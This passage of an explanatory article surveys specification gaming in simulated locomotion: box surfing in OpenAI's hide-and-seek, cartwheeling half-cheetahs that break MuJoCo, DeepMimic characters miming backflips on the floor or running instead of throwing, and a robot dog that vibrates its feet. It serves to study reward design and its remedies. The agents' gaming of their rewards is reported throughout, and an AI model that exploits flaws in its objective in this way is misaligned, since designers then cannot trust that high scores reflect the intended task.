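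A person standing on a cart can't drive it along by pulling on it, because the pull on the cart and the push back on the person cancel out. The agents could move a box they stood on because their "move" action applied a force to their own bodies whether or not they were on the ground. When an agent grabbed the box beneath it, this force moved them both. MuJoCo calculated the result correctly, so box surfing is a body-model exploit, made possible by how the designers built the agents' bodies, and not a contact error.

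The designers did not have to stop the exploit, because the hiders learned to lock every box before building their fort. They learned this after about 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The defence was still incomplete, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

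Whether box surfing was a failure is debatable. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it but found it exciting, and the 2019 paper presents it as one of six stages of increasingly skilled play. The paper also lists it among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment.

Two other tricks did depend on contact. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders used the contact physics to get rid of ramps, and Inverse adds that they did this by pushing the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. In a post reproduced by Tech Monitor, OpenAI wrote that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

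Soft contacts would make both tricks possible. A steady push can force a ramp partway into a wall, and the spring-like force that separates overlapping bodies can throw one of them. This explanation is only a guess, because the reports give no measurements of overlap or speed. They also don't show how often agents used either trick. OpenAI wrote more generally that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

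Baker and colleagues describe remedies that changed the reward, not the physics. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. The team therefore deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square, far more than the 1 point for staying hidden. In a simpler arena they also penalized agents for taking objects outside, which would discourage removing a ramp. Neither penalty would stop a seeker from launching itself off a ramp inside the arena.

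In a variant of the game, agents worked around such a penalty. Hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the team expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This trick required no physics error, and the rules penalized hiders for going near the walls only after the preparation time. When the team applied the penalty throughout the game, the hiders took about twice as long to learn the trick, and they learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

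## Benchmark runners rewarded for speed

Box surfing arose in a game that one team built for its own experiment. Most research on learned movement in the late 2010s instead used a few standard running tasks in MuJoCo, so that researchers could compare different algorithms on the same bodies. These tasks reward almost only forward speed.

### The half-cheetah's reward

The half-cheetah is a two-dimensional animal seen from the side, with one front leg and one back leg. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes the version in the Gymnasium library. Six motors turn the thighs, shins and feet, and each takes a command between −1 and 1. The policy acts every 0.05 seconds, and an episode lasts 1,000 actions, or 50 simulated seconds. After every action the body earns

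reward = forward speed − 0.1 × sum of the six squared commands

with speed in metres per second. Running all six motors at full power costs 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points, so violent control pays whenever it adds more than 0.6 m/s. At 10 m/s, even the largest possible penalty takes away only 6% of what the body earns for speed.

The half-cheetah's reward has no term for posture, and its episode never ends early, so a cheetah that lands on its back can keep earning points for any forward movement. Gymnasium's *Humanoid* task, by contrast, ends the episode when the torso drops too low.

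### Cartwheels at 50 metres per second

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained half-cheetahs with PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict how the body will move. Before each action, it tests many command sequences on this learned model and favours those with the highest predicted reward. Researchers usually tune PETS settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps to plan ahead, by hand, but Zhang and colleagues automated the tuning. One of their methods, population-based training, trained many copies of the learner side by side. After every five episodes, the program replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, usually with slightly altered settings.

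The five best learners averaged about 50,000 points per episode, or 50 per action. Since the control penalty cannot exceed 0.6, the standard reward implies an average speed of 50 to 50.6 m/s, about 180 km/h. Automatically tuned settings scored roughly ten times as high as those chosen by a human expert.

The fastest simulated cheetahs cartwheeled instead of running. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* how a learner can discover that a stumble turns into a cartwheel, and that repeated cartwheels build up far more speed than running. Some cheetahs became so fast that the simulation failed. In one run, MuJoCo warned 40.42 seconds into the episode that an acceleration was undefined, infinite or far too large and that the simulation was unstable.

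The cheetah's cartwheeling is unnatural and, at 50 m/s, very likely a simulator exploit, though a machine of this shape could probably cartwheel slowly. If the cheetah rolls like a wheel with a radius of half a metre, it turns at 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 radians per second, or 57 degrees in each of the engine's 0.01-second time steps. The engine therefore calculates the contact between legs and ground only about six times per turn, which is too coarse to trust. Rerunning the cartwheels with a shorter time step would show how much of the speed came from errors in these calculations.

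One of the tuning methods prevented the cartwheels by accident. This variant of population-based training regularly replaced poor performers with successful learners from earlier in the run. When Zhang and colleagues used it to tune only the planning settings, most cheetahs ended at around 10,000 points with an ordinary running gait. Stumbling lowers the score at first, so the method replaced stumbling learners before they could turn their falls into cartwheels. The reward was the same, and a search that kept learners despite early failures would still have found the exploit.

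In the experiments in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020), the half-cheetah also tended to turn upside down as it sped up. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted its tilt from the reward and stopped the run once the tilt passed 90 degrees. The cut-off probably matters more than the penalty, because it takes away all the points the cheetah could have earned afterwards. If the tilt can be at most π radians, an upside-down cheetah loses only about 3.1 points per action, which is small compared with the reward for an extra 40 m/s.

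### The half-cheetah since 2021

Whether the cartwheel was a failure depends on the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, point out that someone who only wants to compare learning algorithms can take an exploit as a good sign, because the algorithm found a new way to score. That doesn't hold for someone who wants a running robot. Lambert and colleagues worried that researchers were treating MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance. They argued that the best algorithms had nearly reached the limit of realistic motion in the simulator, and called for new tasks.

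Researchers still use the reward given above, which is part of the half-cheetah's current version, v5. *ALMAB-DC* (2026) uses it to compare ways of tuning a learner. Average scores ranged from 6,370 for a simple grid search to 9,602 for the paper's own method. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an AI agent that rewrites training programs raised the score from 3,512 to 7,622. One of its larger gains came from making the learner explore more.

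With the standard reward, the two best scores correspond to speeds of at most 10.2 and 8.2 m/s, so these cheetahs were probably running. The scores alone can't confirm this, because a cheetah that cartwheels at 9 m/s earns as much as one that runs at 9 m/s with equally large motor commands. Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* reports speed and control cost as two separate rewards, which lets researchers choose how to weigh them, but neither reward shows whether the cheetah is running or cartwheeling.

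### A walker that hooked its legs together

Krakovna and colleagues' example of a walker that hooked its legs together and slid comes from *AI Learns To Walk*, a 2019 YouTube video by Code Bullet. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the larger list of cases, adds that the walker was simulated in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine. The walker pushed one leg into the other and slid along on "phantom forces". The reward presumably measured progress along the ground, but the list gives no formula or speeds.

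This is a simulator exploit, much like the skater squeezing her knees together. Either the forces between the legs failed to cancel, or the engine kept pushing the legs apart and the moving legs rubbed against the ground. In the second case, the runner would have moved like Cheney's soft robots, which vibrated across the floor. We can't tell which explanation is right without measurements.

Switching off contact between the legs would remove the phantom forces, but the legs could then pass through each other. Ending the attempt whenever the legs overlap would avoid both problems, provided the designer had anticipated the overlap.

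### Humanoids that crossed obstacle courses

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind tried to get better movement by changing the surroundings instead of the reward. They suspected that odd gaits often work only in one narrow setting, so training on varied courses with hurdles, gaps, slopes and walls might favour more robust gaits.

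Their humanoid had 28 degrees of freedom and 21 motors. Its reward was

reward = min(forward speed, 4) − 0.005 × speed² − 0.05 × offset² − 0.02 × sum of squared commands + 0.02

where the offset is the distance in metres from the centre of the track. The usual cap of 4 m/s meant that the humanoid gained nothing by going faster, so this reward would not have favoured the half-cheetah's extreme speeds. An attempt also ended if the humanoid's head came too close to its feet or, in another version, to the ground. This would have stopped cartwheels, but it placed no limit on what the arms did.

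The humanoids learned to jump gaps, get over hurdles and weave between walls, although the reward had no term for any of these skills. Heess and colleagues concede that the humanoid was prone to "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting points. The paper does not describe the arms, but a short news post, Science Space Robots' *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* (2017), reports that the legs in the video move in a familiar way while the arms "go all over the place".

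A person can run while flailing both arms, so this counts as unnatural motion. It may also be a body-model exploit if the motors moved the arms harder than human muscles could.

Some ugly gaits may not have been specification gaming. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list of cases, reserves the term for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. Heess and colleagues found that some odd gaits earned less reward than others, which suggests that training had got stuck on a poorer solution. Other gaits looked different but earned about as much, so the reward did not favor the more natural ones.

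Training on hurdles helped two simpler bodies, a two-legged walker confined to a plane and a four-legged one, cope better with rubble, slopes, altered friction or altered motor strength in some tests. But hurdle training discourages only movements that make the body trip or slow down. Waving the arms above a hurdle does neither, and may even help the body balance. Heess and colleagues did obtain several humanoids with pleasing gaits on each terrain, but a person had to identify them.

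### Penalties too weak to matter

All of these published rewards already penalize effort. The table shows how little extra speed offsets the penalty for running every motor at its limit. It assumes that the commands in Heess and colleagues' tasks range from −1 to 1, as the half-cheetah's do.

| Body | Motors | Cost of full power per action | Extra speed that repays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 m/s |
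| Gymnasium *Humanoid* | 17 | 0.27 | 0.22 m/s |
| Heess and colleagues' planar walker | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 m/s |
| Heess and colleagues' four-legged body | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 m/s |
| Heess and colleagues' humanoid | 21 | 0.42 | about 0.4 m/s |

The planar walker has the same penalty as the half-cheetah but earns 10 points for each metre per second, so the penalty is ten times weaker relative to the reward for speed. If six of the humanoid's 21 motors move its arms, flailing them at full power subtracts 0.12 points, which running roughly 0.12 m/s faster would make up for.

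The obvious remedy is a larger penalty on energy use. Yu, Turk and Liu explain in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (2018) that designers avoid this because they fear the body will not learn the task at all. Their own method used a strong penalty and no recordings of real movement.

They trained a pair of legs with a pelvis, a full humanoid, a four-legged animal and a six-legged creature. Leaving out smaller terms for leaning and drifting sideways, the reward was

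reward = bonus for staying up − a × |average speed − target speed| − b × size of the torques

The size of the torques is the square root of the sum of their squares. Strictly, this measures effort rather than energy, because it also penalizes a motor for holding a bent knee in place. The target speed removes any reason to go as fast as possible.

For the legs walking at 1 m/s, the bonus was 4, a was 3 and b was 0.4. Standing still earned about 4 − 3 = 1 point per action, minus the penalty for the effort of standing. The walk that Yu and colleagues obtained had an average torque size of 2.01, which earned about 4 − 0.4 × 2.01 = 3.2 points. Walking scores much higher, but an untrained controller can't yet walk, and its attempts are penalized for effort and end in falls. Trained directly with this penalty, the legs typically learned to stand still or to fall slowly.

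With b reduced to 0.1, the legs did learn to walk, but the motion was jerky and the average torque size was 5.96. This is because the lower weight makes the penalty for large torques small. A torque size of 5.96 subtracts 0.6 points and one of 2.01 subtracts 0.2, so a smooth gait gains only 0.4 points on a total of nearly 4.

### Helper forces and mirror symmetry

Yu and colleagues kept the strong penalty and made the task easier at the start. A virtual spring held the pelvis near the centre line, and a second force pushed it forward towards the target speed. As the character improved, the program weakened both forces and finally removed them.

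Before reducing the help, the program checked that the character could stay up for at least six seconds. Yu and colleagues realised that a character could pass this test by standing still, so they also required it to earn at least 70% of the score it had earned with full help.

Their other addition was a mirror-symmetry loss. Suppose the left leg is forward and the policy sends a command of 0.5 to the left hip. In the mirrored pose, with the right leg forward, it should send 0.5 to the right hip. If it sends 0.3 instead, the squared difference is 0.04. The loss adds up these differences over all the motors and 20,000 sampled moments, and training tries to reduce it:

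symmetry loss = sum of ‖command − mirrored command in the mirrored pose‖²

Training minimizes its usual objective plus four times this quantity. Yu and colleagues kept the quantity out of the reward because it depends directly on the policy's parameters. The learning algorithm assumes that changing the policy changes how likely each action is, but not the reward for taking it.

The loss compares commands in mirrored poses, so it doesn't force the body to look symmetric at every moment. A humanoid carrying a 10-kilogram object in its right hand could still move its left side more vigorously to compensate.

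The table gives the results for the two-legged characters. The symmetry index is the difference between the average torques of the left and right legs, divided by their mean, so 0 means equal effort.

| Task and training | Average torque size | Symmetry index |
|---|---|---|
| Legs walking, weak penalty only | 5.96 | 0.042 |
| Legs walking, strong penalty and helper forces | 2.98 | 0.113 |
| Legs walking, symmetry loss added | 2.01 | 0.015 |
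| Legs running, strong penalty and helper forces | 6.05 | 0.498 |
| Legs running, symmetry loss added | 5.57 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid walking, strong penalty and helper forces | 7.84 | 0.069 |
| Humanoid walking, symmetry loss added | 6.20 | 0.008 |
| Humanoid running, strong penalty and helper forces | 18.56 | 0.039 |
| Humanoid running, symmetry loss added | 17.10 | 0.014 |

In walking, the strong penalty and helper forces together halved the leg torque, and the symmetry loss reduced it by another third. In running, the symmetry loss reduced the torque by less than a tenth but made the effort far more even between the legs. Two legs can work equally hard on average and still move badly, so the index of evenness is a crude measure of natural motion. The jerky walk with the weak penalty scored better on it than the walk with helper forces alone.

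The gaits also suited the speed. The legs walked at 1 m/s and ran at 5 m/s, with both feet leaving the ground, and the four-legged animal trotted at 2 m/s. At 7 m/s it trotted or galloped, depending on the random starting point.

### What the penalties left open

Yu and colleagues set the torque limits by their own impression of how strong each joint should be, and their penalties didn't correct the body itself. When they greatly increased the humanoid's leg strength, it hopped. A penalty on effort reduces the reward for such a gait, but doesn't depend on whether a human leg could produce it.

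The training aids also created a loophole. In an earlier version, Yu and colleagues placed walls on either side of the character to stop it from falling sideways, then gradually moved them apart. The character learned to lean on a wall because this reduced the penalty for falling. As the gap widened, it leaned further, until the walls were too far away and it fell over.

Strong penalties can also produce a different kind of unnatural motion. The walking humanoid mostly let its arms hang and swung them much less than people do, although it did swing them when running. The weights also still needed adjusting for each task, and the penalty weight b was 0.4 for the walking legs but 0.15 for the running humanoid. Later designers wrote much longer lists of penalties for legged robots, and added penalties for effort and pain to muscle-driven models.

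The method's great advantage is that it works for bodies no one can record, such as the six-legged creature. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their results for humans and familiar animals still looked worse than animation based on real movement, and suggested motion capture as one way to improve them.

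## DeepMimic: humanoids rewarded for matching recorded human motion

Penalties on effort and asymmetry made Yu and colleagues' characters walk more calmly, but neither penalty describes how people walk. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation*, Kwiatkowski, Alvarado and colleagues (2022) write that the criteria for natural motion are difficult to determine, and they treat imitating motion capture as the obvious alternative. Two groups built rewards from recorded motion within a year of each other, one using a learned classifier and the other a fixed formula.

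### A classifier trained on a few seconds of walking

Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, trained a neural network called a discriminator to tell recorded motion from simulated motion. For each moment of movement it estimates the probability D that the moment came from a recording, and the character earns

reward = −log(1 − D)

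A moment that the discriminator rates at 50% receives a reward of 0.69, and one that it rates at 90% receives 2.3. The program trains the character and the discriminator in turn, so the character has to remove increasingly subtle differences from the recorded motion. Later style rewards build on this idea.

The DeepMind team used a MuJoCo humanoid with 56 motorized degrees of freedom, compared with 21 motors in Heess and colleagues' humanoid. The DeepMind humanoid learned to walk from less than 30 seconds of recordings, and to run and turn on command from less than 10 seconds. It also learned drunken and chicken-like walks from single clips of roughly 10 seconds, although some other clips didn't work.

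The results depended heavily on which features the discriminator received. When it received every joint angle and speed, the character's arms jerked unnaturally. Merel and colleagues blamed noise in the recordings and a mismatch between the recordings and the simulated body's physics. They also suspected that small joint errors added up between the torso and the hands. The motion looked much better when they gave the discriminator only the body's speed and rotation and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis.

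In some runs, a humanoid trained to get up from the floor stood up, fell over and stood up again in a loop. Its reward depended on how closely it matched clips of people getting up, plus a small bonus for having its head at standing height. Repeating the movement may have earned reward because it kept producing motion like that in the clips.

Merel and colleagues had no objective measure of quality and relied on people's judgement of the videos. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) finds that learned classifiers of this kind adapt well to new situations but tend to give coarse rewards and make training unstable. Fixed formulas give more detailed feedback, which suits copying a motion closely.

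### DeepMimic's body and controller

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed formula to compare the character with a recording at every moment. The main character is a humanoid 1.62 metres tall that weighs 45 kilograms and has 13 links and 12 joints. The knees and elbows are hinges with one degree of freedom each, and the other eight joints are ball joints with three each, for a total of 28. The free movement of the pelvis adds six more.

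Each recording lasts about 0.5 to 5 seconds and shows one skill, such as a walk, a cartwheel or a backflip. It contains poses but no forces, so the policy must learn which forces produce the motion. The policy receives the position, rotation and speed of every link, plus a number called the phase, which rises from 0 to 1 as the clip plays.

The policy outputs a target angle for each joint 30 times a second, and PD controllers convert these targets into torques. The Bullet physics engine runs at 1,200 steps a second, so it computes 40 steps for every action.

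Peng and colleagues trained a separate policy for each skill with proximal policy optimization. Learning a typical skill took about 60 million actions, or 23 days of continuous movement, which an eight-core computer simulated in about two days.

### The reward and one worked step

After each action, the character earns

imitation reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

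where

pose = exp(−2 × sum of squared joint-angle errors)

velocity = exp(−0.1 × sum of squared joint-speed errors)

hands and feet = exp(−40 × sum of squared position errors)

centre of mass = exp(−10 × squared position error)

Angles are in radians and distances in metres. Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so the reward for each action can never exceed 1.

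Suppose that at some moment each of the 12 joints is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in angle and 0.5 radians per second in angular velocity, and that one foot and the centre of mass are each 10 centimetres out of place.

| Term | Sum of squared errors | Value of the term | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 12 × 0.1² = 0.12 | exp(−0.24) = 0.787 | 0.511 |
| Velocity | 12 × 0.5² = 3 | exp(−0.3) = 0.741 | 0.074 |
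| Hands and feet | 0.1² = 0.01 | exp(−0.4) = 0.670 | 0.101 |
| Centre of mass | 0.1² = 0.01 | exp(−0.1) = 0.905 | 0.090 |
| Total | | | 0.776 |

The character's reward is about 0.78. A single large error lowers the reward far more than these small ones. If one shoulder is off by 1 radian and every other joint matches, the pose term's contribution falls from 0.65 to 0.09. The hand is then about half a metre out of place, which reduces the hands-and-feet term to almost zero, and the total reward drops to about 0.29.

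### Why a target for every moment leaves less room

Heess and colleagues' humanoid could flail its arms and recover the lost reward by running slightly faster. Under DeepMimic's reward, one misplaced arm loses about 0.7 of a possible 1, and no amount of speed makes up for it. A character that gets a metre ahead of the recording loses nearly all of the 0.25 points for matching the recorded centre of mass and hand and foot positions. DeepMimic compares the whole pose with the recording 30 times a second, and its reward, unlike the half-cheetah's, has an upper limit.

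Frequent feedback also makes learning easier. A character rewarded for speed has to find a gait by chance before it can improve it, while a character with a target pose gets slightly more reward as soon as it bends its knee more accurately.

The formula still has weak points. Once an error is large, increasing it further barely lowers the reward, because the term is already close to zero. And since the four terms are added together, a policy can score near zero on one and still earn reward from the other three.

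### A thrower that ran to the target

To give the character a goal as well as a style, Peng and colleagues combined two rewards:

reward = 0.7 × imitation reward + 0.3 × task reward

In one task, the humanoid had to throw a ball at a target 2.5 to 3.5 metres away while imitating a baseball pitch. The simulation attached the ball to the humanoid's hand and released it at a fixed time. The task reward was exp(−4 × squared distance from ball to target) until the ball hit the target, and 1 from then on. In the other task, the humanoid had to hit a target with its foot while imitating a spin-kick. This target was 0.6 to 0.8 metres away, at a random height and in a random direction.

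Peng and colleagues also trained policies with only one of the two rewards, and tested each policy 100 times.

| Reward used in training | Throws or runs that hit the target | Kicks that hit the target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and task | 75% | 99% |
| Imitation only | 5% | 19% |
| Task only | 93% | 55% |

With only the task reward, the humanoid ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. The reward is practically zero when the ball is 3 metres from the target and 0.37 when it is half a metre away, however it got there. This is specification gaming by unnatural motion, although a person could easily run up to a target with a ball. The strategy also had the highest hit rate of the three, so anyone judging by hit rate alone would have chosen it.

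The recording made running a poor choice. In a separate test without a target, the pitch had an average imitation reward of 0.785, so performing it earns about 0.7 × 0.785 = 0.55 points per action even if the ball misses. A character that ran instead could earn at most 0.3 from the task, plus some imitation reward for any resemblance to a pitch. This protection depends on the weights. If imitation were weighted 0.3 and the task 0.7, the pitch alone would earn only 0.24, and a run that reached the target halfway through could earn 0.35 from the task.

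The recording improved the kick's task result as well as its style. One likely reason is that the targets were 0.8 to 1.25 metres above the ground, and a character learning without a recording seldom gets its foot that high. Imitation alone did badly in both tasks because the recorded movement doesn't change when the target moves.

### Miming on the ground and hopping instead of flipping

The imitation reward has loopholes of its own. Peng and colleagues found two when they removed parts of their training procedure.

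In one version, every attempt lasted the full 20 seconds even if the humanoid fell. It fell over and mimed a backflip while lying on the ground instead of learning to do one. The pose and velocity terms make up 0.75 of the reward. As the paper defines them, they compare the joints rather than the tilt of the whole body, so a character on its back can still earn part of that reward by bending its knees and hips at the right times. To get up, it would have to stop copying the clip for a while, with no immediate gain.

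In the other version, every attempt started from the first pose of the clip. The humanoid learned to make a small backward hop and stay upright. According to *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), a blog post by the DeepMimic team on Robohub, the policy "just cheats by hopping backwards". A jump with a bad landing earns less reward than no jump, so training discourages jumping before the character can land. The character is also very unlikely to complete a flip by accident and receive the reward for it.

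The full method prevents both shortcuts. Early termination ends an attempt when the torso or head touches the ground, and the character receives no reward for the remaining time. DeepMimic discounts future rewards by 5% per action, so earning 0.8 points per action indefinitely is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 points. Miming on the floor for 0.36 points per action would be worth 7.2 points, but early termination reduces that to zero. It also keeps the training data from filling up with failed attempts in which the character struggles on the floor.

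Reference state initialization starts each attempt at a random moment of the clip, with the body in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed, so some attempts begin upside down in mid-air. The character can learn to land before it learns to jump, and it learns early that turning over earns a high reward.

Merel and colleagues had already seen how much starting poses matter when they trained a humanoid to run forward without any reward for imitation. It learned to skip sideways when attempts started from randomized poses. Starting from motion-capture poses instead led to a gait that was clearly more natural, though still awkward.

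The table shows the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without each part. For these tests, every attempt started from the same pose and continued after a fall.

| Skill | Full method | Without random starting points | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin-kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

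Removing early termination cut the scores for the three acrobatic skills by more than half, so the failure was easy to see. The hop was harder to detect because it scored 0.730, or 92% of the real backflip's score. The team had to look at the motion to find out that the humanoid never turned over. The clip lasts 1.75 seconds, and a standing backflip takes well under a second in the air, so a hopping character can match the crouch and the landing, and probably some of the leg movement in between.

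A similar shortcut appeared when Peng and colleagues gave one policy several clips and rewarded it according to whichever clip it matched best. This worked for different kinds of walking and turning. But when they mixed very different skills, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy sometimes imitated only some of them, since this reward doesn't penalize a character for never attempting the harder clip.

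### Skipping the hard part of a dance

Early termination heavily penalizes falling, which can encourage a policy to leave out risky moves. In *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that policies rewarded for tracking tend to sacrifice accuracy in difficult passages, such as fast 360-degree turns, because staying up longer brings a larger total reward.

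Suppose a simulated dancer scores 0.8 points per action, but only 0.2 during a half-second turn if it stays facing forward. With DeepMimic's discount, skipping the turn is worth about 9.6 points and completing it is worth 16. If a dancer that fails the turn falls at once and scores nothing, attempting it gives a higher average score only when more than about 60% of attempts succeed. Nearly all attempts will fail early in training, so the policy may learn to skip the turn before it can reach that success rate.

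Ma and colleagues tested this on a break dance with two 360-degree jump turns. A policy trained with an imitation reward alone failed to reproduce the difficult parts, and the original DeepMimic method failed completely. Their remedy was to end the attempt when the character strayed too far from the recording. The limits were 20 centimetres in each direction for the centre of mass, about 40 degrees for the body and each joint, and 50 centimetres for the hands and feet. A dancer that skips a full turn can't stay within these limits, because its heading differs from the recording by as much as 180 degrees during the turn.

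Within these limits, the character earned 1 point per action no matter how it moved, and that was enough to learn the dance. It also needed less practice than DeepMimic for six of eight simpler skills, but more for a jump and a backflip. Walking, for example, took about 4 million actions instead of 24 million.

The designer then has to judge how wide to make the limits. Tight limits made a cartwheel impossible to learn, and loose ones let the character walk in a more relaxed way than the recorded person. When Ma and colleagues loosened the limits to explore new styles, they also penalised large accelerations, which the looser limits could otherwise allow.

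### High scores under the wrong gravity

Peng and colleagues also trained the humanoid under simulated lunar gravity, about a sixth as strong as Earth's, to copy motions recorded on Earth. The cartwheel scored 0.688, compared with 0.804 under normal gravity, but the spin-kick scored 0.792, higher than the 0.748 in the paper's main results. These results are evidence that the method adapts to different physics, as Peng and colleagues say, but they also mean that a high imitation score can't show that the simulated physics is correct.

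A rough calculation shows why gravity has so little effect on the score. Suppose a kick keeps the body in the air for 0.4 seconds. A jump of that duration raises the centre of mass about 20 centimetres on Earth but only 3 on the Moon. A character on the Moon that matches every joint angle and the timing is therefore about 16 centimetres too low at the top of the jump. It loses about 0.02 points for the centre of mass and 0.15 for the hands and feet, so it still earns 0.83 at its worst moment.

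The higher score doesn't mean that the kick was easier on the Moon. Most of the results in the 2018 paper come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues trained the backflip and running policies three times each and saw consistent behaviour. Scores also depended on how a policy was tested. Under normal gravity, the spin-kick scored 0.748 in the main results but 0.848 in the tests with a fixed starting pose, a bigger difference than the one between the Earth and the Moon.

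Later repetitions show that results for some skills vary greatly between runs. Peng (2025), DeepMimic's first author, trained the method five times on each of 11 skills in the software toolkit *MimicKit*. The average position error for walking was 0.9 centimetres, with a spread of 0.1 between runs. For the cartwheel it was 14.4 centimetres, with a spread of 15.3, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed. These runs left out a rule that ends an attempt when the pose strays too far from the recording. The rule resembles Ma and colleagues' remedy, and Peng writes that it is now standard and generally makes results much more accurate and consistent.

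### Forces and control signals that the reward leaves out

The imitation reward also doesn't measure how hard the motors work or how hard the feet press on the ground. Peng and colleagues copied the humanoid's reference motions, joint by joint, onto a simulated Atlas robot that weighs 170 kilograms. The robot's walk scored 0.988 and the humanoid's 0.985, although the robot pressed down almost four times as hard on average. Over a steady walk, the average downward force on the ground equals the body's weight, which is about 1,670 newtons for Atlas and 440 for the humanoid.

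The humanoid's control signals can be unrealistic too. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) trained DeepMimic's humanoid in MuJoCo with a simplified version of the reward. They recorded the target angles the policy sent to the joints and measured how much of the signal's energy lay above 10 hertz, roughly the fastest people can control their movements, averaging the results over three runs.

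| Motion | Imitation reward only | With a penalty on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| Backflip | 26.6% | 4.0% |
| Table tennis footwork | 27.1% | 5.6% |

Without the penalty, the rapid signals made the motion jittery and could make the feet chatter on the ground. Such shaking barely lowers the imitation reward. If one joint trembles by 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) 12 times a second, DeepMimic's original reward falls by about 0.01 on average. Xie and colleagues' simplified reward would fall even less because it left out joint speeds.

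Their penalty applies to how strongly the policy reacts to small changes in the body. If the ankle moves by 0.01 radians and the policy changes the ankle's target by 0.05, the sensitivity is 5. The penalty adds up the squares of the sensitivities for every pairing of a measurement with a command:

training loss = usual loss + 10 × sum of squared sensitivities

The same weight of 10 worked for every motion. The more common remedy, which subtracts points when successive commands differ, needed tuning for each skill. At a weight of 0.1 it reduced the backflip's rapid signals to 2.8% but slowed learning, and at a weight of 1 the humanoid failed to learn the backflip.

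Designers still use DeepMimic's approach, often with additions, and later systems extend it to large libraries of motion. *mjlab* (2026), a toolkit for training robots, uses it to teach a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot movements such as a triple spin-kick. The reward also penalizes collisions between the robot's own body parts, which discourages them from overlapping.

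## A robot dog that vibrated its feet, and the recordings that stopped it

A tracking reward suits a character that has to reproduce one clip, but a walking robot has to move at different speeds and turn on command. The obvious reward measures only how closely the robot follows its commands. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated A1, a small four-legged robot, with this kind of reward, and it learned to travel by vibrating its feet against the ground. To fix this, they compared 13 hand-written style terms with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd.

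### Three rewards for one robot

During training, the program sent the robot random commands for forward speed (between −1 and 2 m/s), sideways speed and turning rate. The task reward was

task reward = a × exp(−speed error) + b × exp(−turning error)

where a and b are fixed weights. A robot that moves 0.02 m/s too fast still earns exp(−0.02), or 98%, of the points for speed, however its legs produce the motion.

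One policy trained on this reward alone. A second also had the 13 style terms that Rudin and colleagues had written for legged robots, and a third had the learned style reward in place of those terms. Twelve of the 13 terms penalize vertical movement of the body, rolling and pitching, tilt, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of command, collisions, falls, joint angles beyond the lower and upper limits, excessive torque and hard foot contacts. The thirteenth rewards long steps. A designer has to choose a weight for every term, and these range from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 10 for the joint limits. The terms have different units, so the weights don't show which ones matter most.

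Escontrela and colleagues measured the speed each policy reached in simulation and its cost of transport, which is the motors' power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. A value of 1 means that moving the robot forward one metre takes as much mechanical work as lifting it one metre.

| Commanded speed | Speed, task reward only | Speed, 13 terms | Speed, recordings | Cost, task reward only | Cost, 13 terms | Cost, recordings |
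|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The vibrating policy matched the commanded speed best of the three, with an average error of about 0.02 m/s, compared with 0.06 m/s for each of the others. But at 0.4 m/s it did 13 times as much work per metre as the policy trained on recordings.

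Multiplying the cost of transport by the robot's speed and weight gives the power. If the robot weighs 12 kilograms, the vibrating policy used about 690 watts at the lowest speed and 980 at the highest. Its speed nearly quadrupled while its power rose by only 42%, so most of the power probably went into the shaking. The policy trained on recordings used about 45 watts at the lowest speed and 200 at the highest.

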